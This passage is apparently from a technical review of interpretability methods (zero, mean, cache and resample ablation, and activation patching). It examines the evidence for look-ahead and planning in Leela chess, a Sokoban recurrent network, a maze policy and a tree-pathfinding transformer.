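Sandmann and colleagues applied the lens to Leela, which needs an adaptation. Leela normalizes the running total after every sublayer, so the total doesn't pass through the later layers unchanged even if they add nothing. With f for the sublayer, each step is

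h ← LayerNorm(αh + f(h)), where LayerNorm(x) = γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in x. The scale γ and the bias β are fixed vectors learned in training, and α is a constant of about 2.34. Sandmann and colleagues set f(h) to zero in all later layers but keep the normalizations, recomputing μ and σ at each one. α then cancels, because multiplying h by α also multiplies σ by α.

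They keep the scales γ because in a normal run the later scales multiply everything the earlier layers have contributed, and the output stage normally receives activations scaled in that way. They set the biases β to zero because the later layers add them, just as they add the sublayer outputs that the method removes. They concede that the biases probably also help translate between layers, so dropping them could distort the readout. In practice, keeping β made little difference. It changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer and left the set of forgotten puzzles almost the same.

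The tuned lens is an alternative readout that learns a small correction for each layer so that the readout matches the network's final answer as closely as possible. Sandmann and colleagues decided against it because they were looking for cases where a middle layer disagrees with the final answer, and training a tuned lens penalizes that disagreement. Their readout has no trained parameters, so it can't learn to remove the disagreement, but it also can't correct a mismatch between layers.

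### Forgotten puzzles

They used this readout to find 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, which Leela solves at a middle layer but not in its final output. In one, the solution is a rook sacrifice with check on g4. The readout gives this move 88% after layer 10 and 61% after layer 13, the last before the final layer. The final output gives it 12% and ranks a materially safer rook check first. Other puzzles are much closer. In one mate-in-two, the final output gives the winning queen sacrifice 35.99% and a pawn move 36.12%.

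Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues propose that look-ahead finds the solution and that a learned preference for safe play overrides it in the last layers.

The readouts produce sensible chess, which is some evidence that the intermediate solution is real and doesn't come from zeroing the later layers. When Sandmann and colleagues played the readouts against one another, the rating rose from 351 for the input alone to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. The rating wouldn't rise in this way if the output stage were receiving meaningless activations.

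Playing strength doesn't show whether a readout calculated the solution to an individual puzzle, though. In the example that Sandmann and colleagues trace through the layers, early readouts favor greedy captures and later ones favor checks. Among the forgotten puzzles, 77.9% of the solutions are captures and 76.9% are checks. A readout that simply favored such moves would rank many solutions first without any calculation, and a puzzle needs to pass at only one intermediate layer to count. The rook sacrifice on g4 already has 72% after layer 4, long before L12H12 runs.

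Two findings answer this objection for a large share of the puzzles. In 63.4% of them, the right move still ranks first after the final attention sublayer. Reading out at that point zeroes only the last feed-forward sublayer, which leaves much less room for distortion than zeroing ten layers. This is still not a small intervention, because on ordinary positions that sublayer's output is far larger than that of any earlier feed-forward sublayer.

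Sandmann and colleagues also repeated the attention ablation, first measuring its effect on Leela's final output with no layers zeroed. Ablating the L12H12 entry lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles, much as it did in solved ones. They also tested four more heads that Cruz had identified. Ablating L12H17 and L13H3 had effects like those of L12H12, while ablating L11H10 and L11H13 had no visible effect.

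They then measured the same cut at the penultimate layer, where the solution still ranked first. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching the third-move target had a much larger effect than patching a random square.

| Entries set to zero | Right move loses first place | Log odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-to-first-target entry in L12H12 | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
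| Most-attended other entry in L12H12 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Third-to-first-target entries in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| Most-attended other entry in each of the two heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

All these measurements zero the final layer, so the choice of layer alone can't explain the differences between them. The controls displace the right move as often as they do because its lead is often small, with a median probability of 0.39. The log-odds column is less sensitive to small leads, and it shows a wider gap between the look-ahead entries and the controls.

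The rise from 29.9% to 44.4% also shows that L13H3 partly backs up L12H12, so cutting one entry understates how much the solution depends on information about the third move. When both entries are cut, the right move still ranks first in more than half the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because information could reach the first-move target by other paths. Some of the remaining solutions may equally come from rules of thumb.

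Their evidence for the override itself comes from adding a vector to the activations after layer 13, without zeroing anything. The vector makes Leela put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. With it, the network solves 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, while random vectors have far less effect. This fits the idea that a preference for safety suppresses a solution the network already has. But on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the vector recovers 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and also solves 34.4% of those that Leela had not solved at any layer. Some of the recovery must therefore come from a general shift toward aggressive moves, which puzzles reward, rather than from uncovering a solution the network already had.

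Zeroing probably doesn't explain the forgotten puzzles as a group. It could still explain puzzles whose solution ranks first only in early layers, so a study of look-ahead would do better to count those separately.

### Sparse features in language models

Several planning studies of language models from 2025 and 2026 intervene on sparse features instead of zeroing attention weights or whole sublayers. To get these features, researchers train an auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite an activation as a sum of many fixed directions, each multiplied by a strength that is never negative. Training keeps most strengths at exactly zero on any given input. For example, a feature might be active when the model is about to write a particular word, or some words earlier if the model has planned to use that word.

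Zero has a much clearer meaning for a feature than for an ordinary hidden activation, because it is the feature's usual value and means that the feature contributes nothing. Suppose a model has written a line of verse ending in "night", and a feature for the word "light" has strength 8 before the next line begins. Setting the strength to zero subtracts 8 times the feature's direction from the activation and leaves the rest unchanged. If the next line now ends in "bright", the feature probably carried part of a plan to end on "light".

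Switching off a feature can still produce an abnormal combination of activations, because some planned word may always be active in that context. The feature may also be only part of the plan. The sum of features never matches the original activation exactly, and the leftover error, or a second feature with a similar meaning, could preserve the information. Switching one feature off may then have little effect even though the model did plan.

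Researchers sometimes respond by pushing the feature below zero. A strength of −8 makes the change to the activation twice as large and gives the feature a value it never takes on normal text. Besides losing the information that "light" is coming, later layers receive a signal against the word, which can make it less likely than it would have been with no plan at all. In Li and Janson's terms, this part of the effect is spoofing. A negative setting can show that the feature influences the choice of word, but it overstates how much the model relied on the feature. To estimate that reliance, the researcher also needs the result at zero and a control that pushes an unrelated active feature equally far.

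## Replacing activations with means and clearing memory: a Sokoban network

Mean ablation corrects the most obvious fault of zero ablation by keeping a component's typical level. In the earlier example of a number between 4 and 6, the mean is about 5, so the unit that subtracts 3 outputs an ordinary 2 instead of −3. Mean ablation still removes the variation around that level, including any relation between the component's value and the values of other components on the same input.

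### The average of left and right

Suppose two channels of a Sokoban network describe the square where a box stands. When the network plans to push the box left, the left channel is at 0.8 and the right channel is at zero. When it plans to push right, the values are reversed. If the two plans are equally common, each channel's mean is 0.4, but the channels are never both at 0.4 when the network runs normally. Later layers might treat this state as no preference, which is what the researcher wants. They might also treat it as two weak plans at once, or respond in some way that training never shaped.

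Averaging only one of the channels can be worse than averaging both. With the left channel held at 0.4, the pair becomes (0.4, 0) or (0.4, 0.8). A later unit might add the two channels, subtract 0.9 and output the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The sum is 0.8 on normal inputs and when both channels are averaged, so the unit outputs 0. With only the left channel averaged, the sum is 1.2 whenever the plan is to go right, and the unit outputs 0.3.

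Products cause a related problem, and the Sokoban network DRC(3,3) builds its memory by multiplying arrays called gates. Let i be some content and j the fraction of it that the network writes to memory. Suppose i = 0.9 and j = 0.9 on half the inputs, and i = −0.9 and j = 0.1 on the other half. The network writes 0.81 or −0.09, which averages 0.36. If j is held at its mean of 0.5, the network writes 0.45 or −0.45, which averages zero. If i is held at its mean of zero, the network writes nothing. In general E[ij] = E[i]E[j] + Cov(i, j), and mean ablation removes the covariance. It therefore preserves the component's average but can change the averages of quantities that the network computes from it.

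### What "the mean" leaves open

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, another version of the paper on path channels, say only that they take the mean "over some episode distribution". Anyone repeating the experiment has to decide which levels, board squares, time steps and ticks go into the average. (A tick is one of the three passes through the recurrent layers that the network makes before each move.)

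The levels come from Boxoban, a collection with unfiltered, medium and hard sets. Harder levels tend to need longer solutions, so a path channel, which marks future moves, is probably active on more squares in those levels and has a higher mean. At the extreme, a mean over the steps of a single level would contain much of the plan for that level.

The choice of squares to average over can matter more than the choice of levels. Suppose a box will be pushed down from 3 of the board's 100 squares, and the matching path channel is 0.9 on those squares and zero elsewhere. Its mean over all squares is 0.027, so using that value everywhere is almost the same as zero ablation. Using a separate mean for each square would preserve different information, such as the location of the border, because the edge squares are walls in every Boxoban level.

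Averaging over time gives long episodes more weight. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) observed that once a wrong push has made a level unsolvable, the network walks in circles until the time limit of 120 steps. The median solution for the training levels takes 30 steps. A failed episode can therefore contribute four times as many steps as a typical solved one, nearly all of them after the level has become unsolvable.

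Ticks matter because some channels do different things at different ticks. One group of channels spreads the next action over the whole grid, but only at the last of the three ticks. A mean taken over all three would insert part of that signal at the first tick, where the network doesn't normally produce it.

### Means in the gates

Each recurrent layer of DRC(3,3) carries two arrays from tick to tick, a cell state c and a hidden state h. It updates them as follows, where ⊙ multiplies two arrays number by number:

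c = f ⊙ c_prev + i ⊙ j

h = o ⊙ tanh(c)

The layer computes the four gates i, j, f and o from the encoded image, the hidden state of the layer below and its own previous hidden state, h_prev. The forget gate f lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old cell state is kept. The gate i is the new content, between −1 and 1, and j is the fraction of it written to the cell state. The output gate o also lies between −1 and 1, so it can reverse the sign of a value as well as scale it.

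At the first tick of a step, memory from the previous step enters mainly through c_prev, which passes through the forget gate, and h_prev, which feeds all four gates. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced one array at a time with its mean, at the first tick of every step and in all three layers, and measured the solve rate on medium levels.

| Array set to its mean | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| Forget gate f | 2.66% ± 0.03% |
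| Cell state c | 21.28% ± 0.04% |
| Gate i, gate j, gate o or hidden state h, each on its own | 100%, with no level solved |

These falls must be relative, because a drop of 100 percentage points would require the intact network to solve every level. It can't be doing so, since extra thinking time raises its solve rate. The narrow error bars are easy to read too much into because they don't account for the choice of mean.

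Setting the forget gate f to its mean still keeps the old cell state, c_prev, at the usual rate. The small drop shows that the network seldom needs to vary that rate at the first tick, but it is little evidence of whether the network could do without c_prev. Setting f to zero would be a different experiment because it would erase c_prev. Taufeeque and colleagues found one place where the forget gate matters, in channels that accumulate the next action.

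Replacing the cell state removes more and lowers the solve rate by about a fifth. Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the network they could leave out of their analysis, and concluded that they could approximate the update as c ≈ μ + i ⊙ j, with μ constant. The loss may be acceptable for that purpose, but it is a poor reason to say that the cell state plays no part in planning, since the lost levels could be the ones that need the longest plans. Taufeeque and colleagues warn against concluding that the network ignores its past, because most of the information from the previous step travels through h_prev.

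The total collapse in the last row is the hardest result to interpret. Besides the plan, the hidden state contains the positions of targets and boxes and the channels from which the network reads its next action, so a solve rate of zero doesn't identify which loss was responsible. The ablation also applies to only one tick in three, and the other two still receive the encoded image. A network that had only lost some information at the first tick would probably solve a few easy levels, so the fixed values may be causing errors in the later ticks.

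Levels with a single box one push from its target need no planning, so they could serve as the control. If the agent fails on those too, the collapse in performance reflects general damage.

### Clearing the memory of chosen channels

To find out which channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues used a more selective method, the single-step cache ablation. It works like this at step t:

1. Run a copy of the network on the previous observation, starting from a state of all zeros.
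2. Take the hidden state that this fresh run produces, and copy its values for the chosen channels over the values that the real network carried forward.
3. Leave the other channels alone and let the network process the current observation as usual.

The swap removes everything the network accumulated over earlier steps and leaves only what it can compute from a single image of the board. In the fresh run, c_prev and h_prev are zero at the first tick, so the term f ⊙ c_prev vanishes, c equals i ⊙ j, and the gates depend only on the image and on what the layers below have just computed from it. The second and third ticks build on that result. To keep long-term information out, the researcher has to repeat the swap at every step, because otherwise the network will rebuild its memory.

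The network can do a little planning within a single step. Information moves one square per convolution, and a step contains nine layer computations in sequence, so a fresh run can mark a short path near a box or a target. If a box has to travel a dozen squares around a wall, the fresh run may mark both ends of the route but not the middle. The cache ablation removes only the part of a plan that takes more than one step to build, so it probably understates how much the network relies on these channels for planning overall.

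| Channels whose memory was cleared | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random subset of the path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

Clearing 37 path channels reduced performance about four times as much as clearing the random subset of 37 other channels, so the number of channels cleared doesn't explain the difference. Before measuring these effects, Taufeeque and colleagues had sorted the channels by inspecting what they represent, so the comparison isn't circular.

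They describe the figures as the percentage drop compared to the original network, which also suggests relative falls. The two readings give very different remaining solve rates. If the intact network solved a hypothetical 70% of levels, a relative fall of 57.6% would leave 30% solved, while a fall of 57.6 percentage points would leave 12%. The fourfold ratio between the two groups of 37 is the same on either reading.

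The other channels matter for play despite the 10.5% figure, because they include four that pass the next action to the output. In a separate test on 10,000 moves, Taufeeque and colleagues edited these four to make the agent take a different action, and succeeded 99.7% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the channels that mark box and agent movements. The channels with the most direct control over the next move are therefore in the group where clearing memory does the least harm. This is probably because the network recomputes the next action at every step and doesn't need the old value. Cache ablation measures how much the network depends on stored information, which is the right measure for a claim about where a plan is kept.

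Clearing memory can also worsen an agent's performance without destroying a plan. DRC(3,3) often walks in a circle at the start of a level, which gives it more steps to improve its plan before it pushes a box. An agent with no memory that always takes its top-ranked action would repeat the circle until time ran out, because it would choose the same move each time it saw the same board. Some of the 57.6% could come from such loops, which a researcher could check by counting repeated positions in the failed episodes.

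### Cutting the competition between plans

Taufeeque and colleagues also ablated weights. The network's channels affect one another through kernels, which are small grids of weights. Many of the weights between path channels for different directions are negative, so a strong plan to push a box down suppresses a plan to push it right. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

They tested it on a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. In the intact network, both paths start with similar activations, and within about two steps the slightly stronger one shuts off the other. When they set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both paths stayed active. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a talk about the work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues make the stronger claim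 that the network can no longer select a plan.

As with attention weights, zero is a clearer baseline for a kernel than for a hidden state. But suppression also has a typical strength, and removing it entirely might raise activations in both channels everywhere. Two plans could then survive because activations are higher for all plans. Replacing the message that passes through the kernel with its mean would keep the usual amount of suppression while removing its dependence on the rival plan. Even without that control, the result is fairly convincing, since general damage would be unlikely to leave two complete paths intact. However, it comes from one constructed Sokoban level, so it shows how the mechanism works but not how often play depends on it.

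In a second experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues studied dead ends. When a planned path runs into a wall, negative activations spread back along it and weaken the rest of the path. The researchers replaced the negative activation at a square with its absolute value and checked whether the neighboring square on the path still lost activation. This prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, which mark moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead, and in 48.9% for short-term channels. The researchers attribute the lower figure partly to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as the competition between directions.

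The slides describe this as ablating negative activations and report that the agent then ignores the wall. But changing −0.6 to +0.6 removes the warning and also adds a false signal, as pushing a sparse feature below zero does. The experiment provides good evidence that the sign of the activation controls whether a path survives, but less evidence about how much the network relies on the warning.

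### Edits that contradict the rest of the board

The 2024 paper offers a useful caution about changing one square at a time. Its experiments used probes, simple linear models trained to read the network's planned moves from its activations. To insert a move, Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change to the activation h that would bring the probe's score for that move up to a chosen strength α:

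h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's weight vector. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores for the other directions to zero. *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) had used a simpler edit on 200 handmade levels, adding the probe's vector without adjusting its size. Taufeeque and colleagues say they needed the adjusted version to see effects on standard hard levels.

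With the probe for box movements, the agent followed the inserted direction 49.3% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping a box. For the agent's own movements, the probe's figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. A low strength α often had no effect, and a high one could make the agent act at random.

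When Taufeeque and colleagues inserted a bad plan, the network usually found a better one as soon as the intervention stopped. They suggest, but didn't test, that this and some of the failures occurred because they had edited only the square of the current box, target or agent. The activations on other squares may still have contained contradictory information, which made the network malfunction.

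The same difficulty applies to ablation. Suppose a researcher blanks a path channel on one square in the middle of a route. The activations on either side still encode a path into and out of the gap, and the network has kernels that extend a planned path from each square to the next, which could refill the gap at the next tick. Play would then continue normally, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the channel. Clearing a group of path channels over the whole board, as the cache ablation does, also removes the neighbors' information, but it can't show which part of the route mattered.

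### Ablating at every step of an episode

DRC(3,3) carries its state from move to move, so errors from a repeated ablation can build up inside the network as well as on the board.

Inside the network, each step starts from the state that the previous step left behind. Suppose every ablation shifts that state by an amount ε in the same direction, and a fraction ρ of any shift survives to the next step. After T steps the total shift is

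ε(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(T−1)) = ε(1 − ρ^T) / (1 − ρ), for ρ ≠ 1.

With ρ = 0.5, the shift never exceeds 2ε. After 30 steps, it reaches about 9.6ε with ρ = 0.9 and about 164ε with ρ = 1.1. The real network isn't this simple, but the arithmetic shows why a replacement that is harmless when made once can be very damaging when repeated.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested DRC(3,3) on very large levels and found that plan activations in the intact network fade as a path gets longer. When they multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, the plans extended further and the network solved some levels that the original couldn't. At 1.4, on a level of 40 × 40 squares, the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed rapidly and at random. The intact network therefore seems to damp disturbances, but only up to a point, and an ablation that raises activations could bring it closer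 to that point.

A wrong move changes every later observation, and a small delay in planning can cause one. In levels that the network solves only when given six extra thinking steps, without them it puts the first box on a target about four steps too early, which can block the solution. An ablation that only slowed the growth of a plan could cause the same mistake, leaving the level unsolvable for all later steps.

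A researcher can separate the two kinds of build-up by changing when the ablation runs and which boards the network sees:

| Procedure | What can accumulate |
|---|---|
| Ablate at one step and score only the next move | Nothing |
| Ablate at every step, but feed in the boards recorded from an intact run | Changes inside the network |
| Ablate at one step, then let the agent play on | Consequences on the board, and whatever remains of the internal change |
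| Ablate at every step while the agent plays | Both |

The solve rates for the gate and cache ablations come from the last procedure. Running the second procedure on the same levels would show how often the ablated network chooses a different move before its mistakes have changed the board.

Repetition also affects the two baselines differently. A mean computed from intact episodes reflects boards that a competent player reaches, so it may no longer be typical of what the network would compute once the ablated agent has pushed a box into a corner. The cache ablation takes its replacement from the board the agent saw one step earlier, so the replacement stays relevant even after the agent has gone wrong.

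## Replacing activations with those from another position

The cache ablation takes its replacement values from a second run of the same Sokoban network on a real board. Resample ablation and counterfactual patching also insert values that the network computed, but take them from a donor position.

Values that the network produces in normal runs can still form an abnormal combination if they come from different donors. For example, two Sokoban channels are at (0.8, 0) when the network plans to push a box left and at (0, 0.8) when it plans to push right. Copying both channels from one donor always gives one of these two states. If each channel gets its own random donor, a quarter of the draws give (0.8, 0.8) and another quarter give (0, 0), neither of which occurs in normal runs.

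The copied values can also clash with everything the researcher didn't replace, as with the queen mate copied into a puzzle where White has no queen. They may also carry a plan from the donor position. Cruz found signs of this when he patched Leela's activations one square at a time. In most of his plots, squares that play no part in the solution start to matter in the last layer. The square responsible was usually the destination of Leela's preferred move in the donor position. A move's score depends only on the squares where it starts and ends, so a patch at that destination can raise the score of the donor's move without changing the correct move's score.

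Log-odds reduction can't distinguish the insertion of a rival plan from a loss of information. Suppose the right move has a probability of 80%, and a patch makes a previously negligible move twice as likely as the right one while leaving all other scores unchanged. The right move falls to 31%, a log-odds reduction of 2.2, although the network has lost nothing that supported it. A simple check is to record the probability of the donor's best move as well. If that move gains far more than the other alternatives, the patch has probably inserted a rival plan.

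### The case for a random donor

Much of the case for resampling comes from causal scrubbing, a method that tests an explanation of a network by swapping activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable. If a component doesn't matter for some behavior, replacing its activation with one from another input shouldn't affect that behavior. Supporters of the method raise three objections to using a zero or a mean instead.

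One objection to replacing activations with zero or the mean is that both values take the network off its normal distribution in an arbitrary way. The objection to zero is weaker for networks designed to give zero a special meaning, which Leela was not. For example, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models that set most values to zero at many points and use a normalization chosen to give zero this role.

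A fixed value can also shift the output in a direction that happens to help or hurt on the test set. For example, a component of Leela might be irrelevant to a set of puzzles but have a mean value that raises the scores of captures. Mean ablation would then improve play on puzzles that a capture solves and worsen it on the rest. The researcher would see an effect in both cases, although the component does nothing useful in either. Values from random donors avoid this systematic shift because they vary as the component's values normally do.

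The remaining objection is that removing a component's variation can hide the network's dependence on it. Suppose one head's output encodes whether a rook can mate on h4, and a backup head takes over only when that output is close to zero. Zeroing the first head switches on the backup, and play hardly changes. Replacing its output with one from a donor position where the answer is the opposite leaves the backup off and gives later layers wrong information, so play gets much worse. Zeroing shows that the network can play almost as well without the first head's output, while resampling shows that it normally uses that output.

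The reply is that a donor pushes the network toward a particular wrong answer, as in the example of the athletes and their sports. Miller and colleagues also measured this effect on the circuit that completes sentences with "Mary". They ablated everything outside the circuit and checked how much of the full model's preference for the right name survived. Less of it survived with resampled activations than with mean activations. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated whole components (p = 10⁻⁵) but not when they ablated connections.

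They also found that with mean ablation, more of the preference survived as they averaged over more prompts. This makes sense because a mean over one prompt is just that prompt's activation, and averaging over more prompts cancels out the details of individual donors.

The bias does no harm when the claim is that a component is irrelevant, because replacing an irrelevant component's activation should not change the output, wherever the replacement comes from. Causal scrubbing mainly uses resampling for claims of this kind. Planning studies usually claim that a component is important and use the size of the drop as evidence, so the bias makes their evidence look stronger than it is.

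The results also depend on which inputs serve as donors. On the same sentence task, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) conditioned the replacements on the full model's errors, and the circuit then reproduced the model's exact errors more often. A chess study that draws donors only from puzzles that Leela solves will tend to insert confident plans meant for a different position. Donors from quiet positions might disrupt the same component less.

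### Three kinds of donor

A donor can be a random position, a position with the same plan but other details, or a matched position with a different best move. They replace different parts of what a component carries:

| Donor | What the replacement changes | What it isolates | Expected result if the component carries only the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | Everything specific to the original position | Whether the output depends on the component at all | Play gets worse |
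| Same plan, other details | Everything except the plan | Whether the plan is all that the output needs from the component | Play stays the same |
| Matched position with a different best move | Only what follows from the chosen difference | Where the network holds the consequences of that difference | Play gets worse |

A donor position with the same plan gives the most convincing positive result, because the hypothesis predicts that play will not get worse, and general damage could not produce that result. If play gets worse, the component may carry something besides the plan, or other details of the donor position may conflict with the rest of the run.

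Good same-plan donors are hard to find in chess. For the knight-sacrifice puzzle, a researcher would need other positions in which a rook mates on h4 after a sacrifice on g6. It may be easier to create such positions by moving a pawn that plays no part in the line and checking that Leela's top moves stay the same. In simpler environments, researchers can generate as many donors as they like.

### Same goal or different goal in a maze

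In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) compared donors that had the same goal as the original to donors that had a different one. They studied a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

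About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that mark the location of the cheese. They replaced the activations in those 11 with the ones from another maze, then checked the network's top action at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, that action changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

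The same-cheese donor is a good control because it changes the same 11 channels and also brings in details of another maze. The 11% therefore includes any damage from clashing details and any use the network makes of other information in those channels. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network makes a little use of that information. The gap of 29 percentage points depends on the cheese's location.

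The 40% is not the share of mazes in which the network uses the cheese's location. A new location often lies along the same branch from the decision square, so the correct action doesn't change. The network also ignores the cheese in many mazes. In a larger set of about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, it failed to reach the cheese in roughly 29%.

When the donor had its cheese in a different place, the network behaved as if the cheese were there, at least in the examples that Mini and colleagues show. It went to the cheese when the donor's cheese was near the corner and ignored it when the donor's cheese was far away. This is better evidence that these channels represent a goal than a mere loss of performance would be. But the original location probably also survived in other channels. Editing the 11 channels directly gave the researchers less control over the network's route than moving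 the cheese did, so they infer that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese.

Another of their experiments comes closer to pure removal. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the agent at its starting square, and took the difference in activations across all 128 channels. Subtracting this difference made cheese-seeking actions much less likely at the decision squares of 100 mazes. When the agent is at the starting square, the subtraction gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese. All later layers depend only on these channels, so they receive no conflicting information. At other squares, the subtraction only approximates the activations without cheese.

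### Donors that share one step of a path

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) used same-plan donors to test each step of a proposed algorithm. They trained a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer to find paths in 16-node binary trees. The input lists the tree's edges, a goal and the root, and the network has to output the path from the root to the goal. It gave the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

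To choose the next node, the network must determine which branch leads to the goal. The researchers proposed that it starts at the goal and climbs one level per layer. On this account, the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, so the head in layer 4 should write the node three edges above the goal.

For each head, they therefore took the donor from a different tree that had the same node in that place. The edges elsewhere could differ. If the account is right, the head's output on the donor should be as good as the original. They scored the result with a formula from causal scrubbing:

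score = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L_model is the normal loss, L_random is the loss of a model that gives every output the same probability, and L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacement. If the normal loss is 0.1 and the random loss is 2.8, a scrubbed loss of 0.37 gives a score of 90%. The score falls below zero if the network does worse than uniform guessing, which can happen when a donor makes it assign high probability to a wrong answer.

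For paths of up to five edges, the score stayed close to 100%. This is strong evidence for the proposed algorithm, since arbitrary damage would have changed the network's predictions. On longer paths, the first four heads still behaved largely as proposed, but replacing the outputs of the last two made the network predict wrong answers with high confidence.

The likely reason is that these two heads also do another job. When the goal is too far away, they favor children of the current node that are not dead ends. An output copied from a different tree would favor nodes that suit that tree, even if it had the right node above the goal. The donors matched only on the part of the plan that the hypothesis specified, and the failure showed that the heads also carried other information.

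Brinkmann and colleagues then looked at how the network handles goals more than five edges away. It seems to store pieces of the path at input positions it no longer uses for anything else, which they call register tokens. They replaced the activations at those positions after layer 4 with activations from other trees that also had long paths and a choice between branches. Over 10 runs of 1,000 samples each, they measured the change in the gap between the scores of the right and wrong nodes. The replacement had no effect on paths of up to four edges, a minimal effect on paths of five and a significant effect on longer ones.

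The donors in this experiment supplied false pieces of path, so the drop on long paths probably overstates how much the stored pieces contribute. The difference between long and short paths is more informative. The same replacement did nothing on short paths, so foreign activations at these positions don't damage the network in general. Brinkmann and colleagues tested only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upward, and the network may use different positions for other orders.

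### Changing one piece in Leela's input

Jenner and colleagues wanted donors that differ from a puzzle in one detail that matters to the solution but isn't obvious. They generated candidates by making a single change to the board, of one of three types:

- adding a pawn of either color to an empty square
- removing a pawn
- moving any other piece to an empty square

After they had discarded illegal positions, a typical puzzle had a few hundred candidates. They filtered these with both Leela and the weak network that had helped them choose the puzzles:

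1. Leela had to give the original solution less than 10% on the changed board.
2. The weak network's log odds for that move could not fall by more than 0.2. If it had given the move 5%, for instance, it still had to give it at least 4.1%.
3. Leela's estimate of the position could not improve much for the player to move. The limit was a rise of 0.1 in the probability of winning minus the probability of losing.

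They chose the remaining candidate that changed the weak network's probabilities least across all moves. They measured the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

The weak network screens out changes with obvious consequences, such as a pawn that attacks the square where the solution lands. The limit on improvement reduces the problem of rival plans. Without it, the solution would be worse in many donors only because they offered something much better, such as a free queen, and a patch could then carry information about the queen into the original puzzle. The limit can't remove this problem, because the original solution has less than 10% of the probability in the donor and other moves must share more than 90%.

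Jenner and colleagues then ran Leela on the original puzzle and patched in the donor's activation on one square after one layer. In early layers, patching the square with the changed piece had the largest effect, because nothing else in the input differs. In the last layers, the landing square of the player's first move had the largest effect, because Leela computes the move's score from that square. The interesting result came in between, at layer 10, where patching the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds of the solution by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

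For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the changed square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. These maximums averaged 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. This method favors the comparison squares because it uses the most damaging one in each puzzle, but the third move's landing square still had more than three times the effect.

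The square of the opponent's reply didn't stand out in the same way. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best answer doesn't make the first move look any worse.

They first found L12H12 by patching heads in the same way, then zeroed one of its attention weights. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement adds some support to the result. Patching a head's output can introduce a rival plan, for example, which zeroing an attention weight can't do.

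### What the selection does to the number

The figure of 1.88 depends heavily on how Jenner and colleagues chose the donors. If they had patched all 64 squares after layer 10, the later layers would have received exactly what they receive in the donor position, and the solution's probability would have dropped from at least 50% to about the donor's level, below 10%. A complete patch would therefore reduce the log odds by more than about 2.2 in every puzzle, and by more than 4.4 if the solution started at 90%. Jenner and colleagues used the experiment to locate the large effect that this selection guarantees.

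The log-odds reduction of 1.88 measures how much of a deliberately chosen difference between two boards is represented at the third-move square after layer 10, not how much Leela relies on that square in general. A random legal change to the board would usually matter less, so patching would give a smaller number for the same network. Log-odds reductions therefore can't be compared directly between studies that choose donor positions by different rules.

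The selection could also favor look-ahead. A change that stops Leela from favoring a move but barely affects the weak network probably works through some later consequence, so its effects are more likely to appear on the squares of later moves. This makes the donors useful for finding a look-ahead mechanism if there is one, but the gap between 1.88 and 0.55 was measured only with changes of this kind. Repeating the measurement with changes that also affect the weak network would show how much of the gap remains.

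The result isn't circular, though, because Jenner and colleagues filtered on the outputs of the two networks and did not tune the filters on patching results. The filters did not use the third move or its square. A network that relied on rules of thumb could have spread the difference over many squares, or kept it near the changed piece.

A small effect at some square is harder to interpret, because the patch leaves in place whatever information the two boards share.

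### Puzzle types and longer lines

In Cruz's 112 puzzles, where the opponent recaptures on the first-move square, patching L12H12 reduced the log odds by 0.73 on average, the largest effect of any head on three-move puzzles. L12H12 mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in lines that don't.

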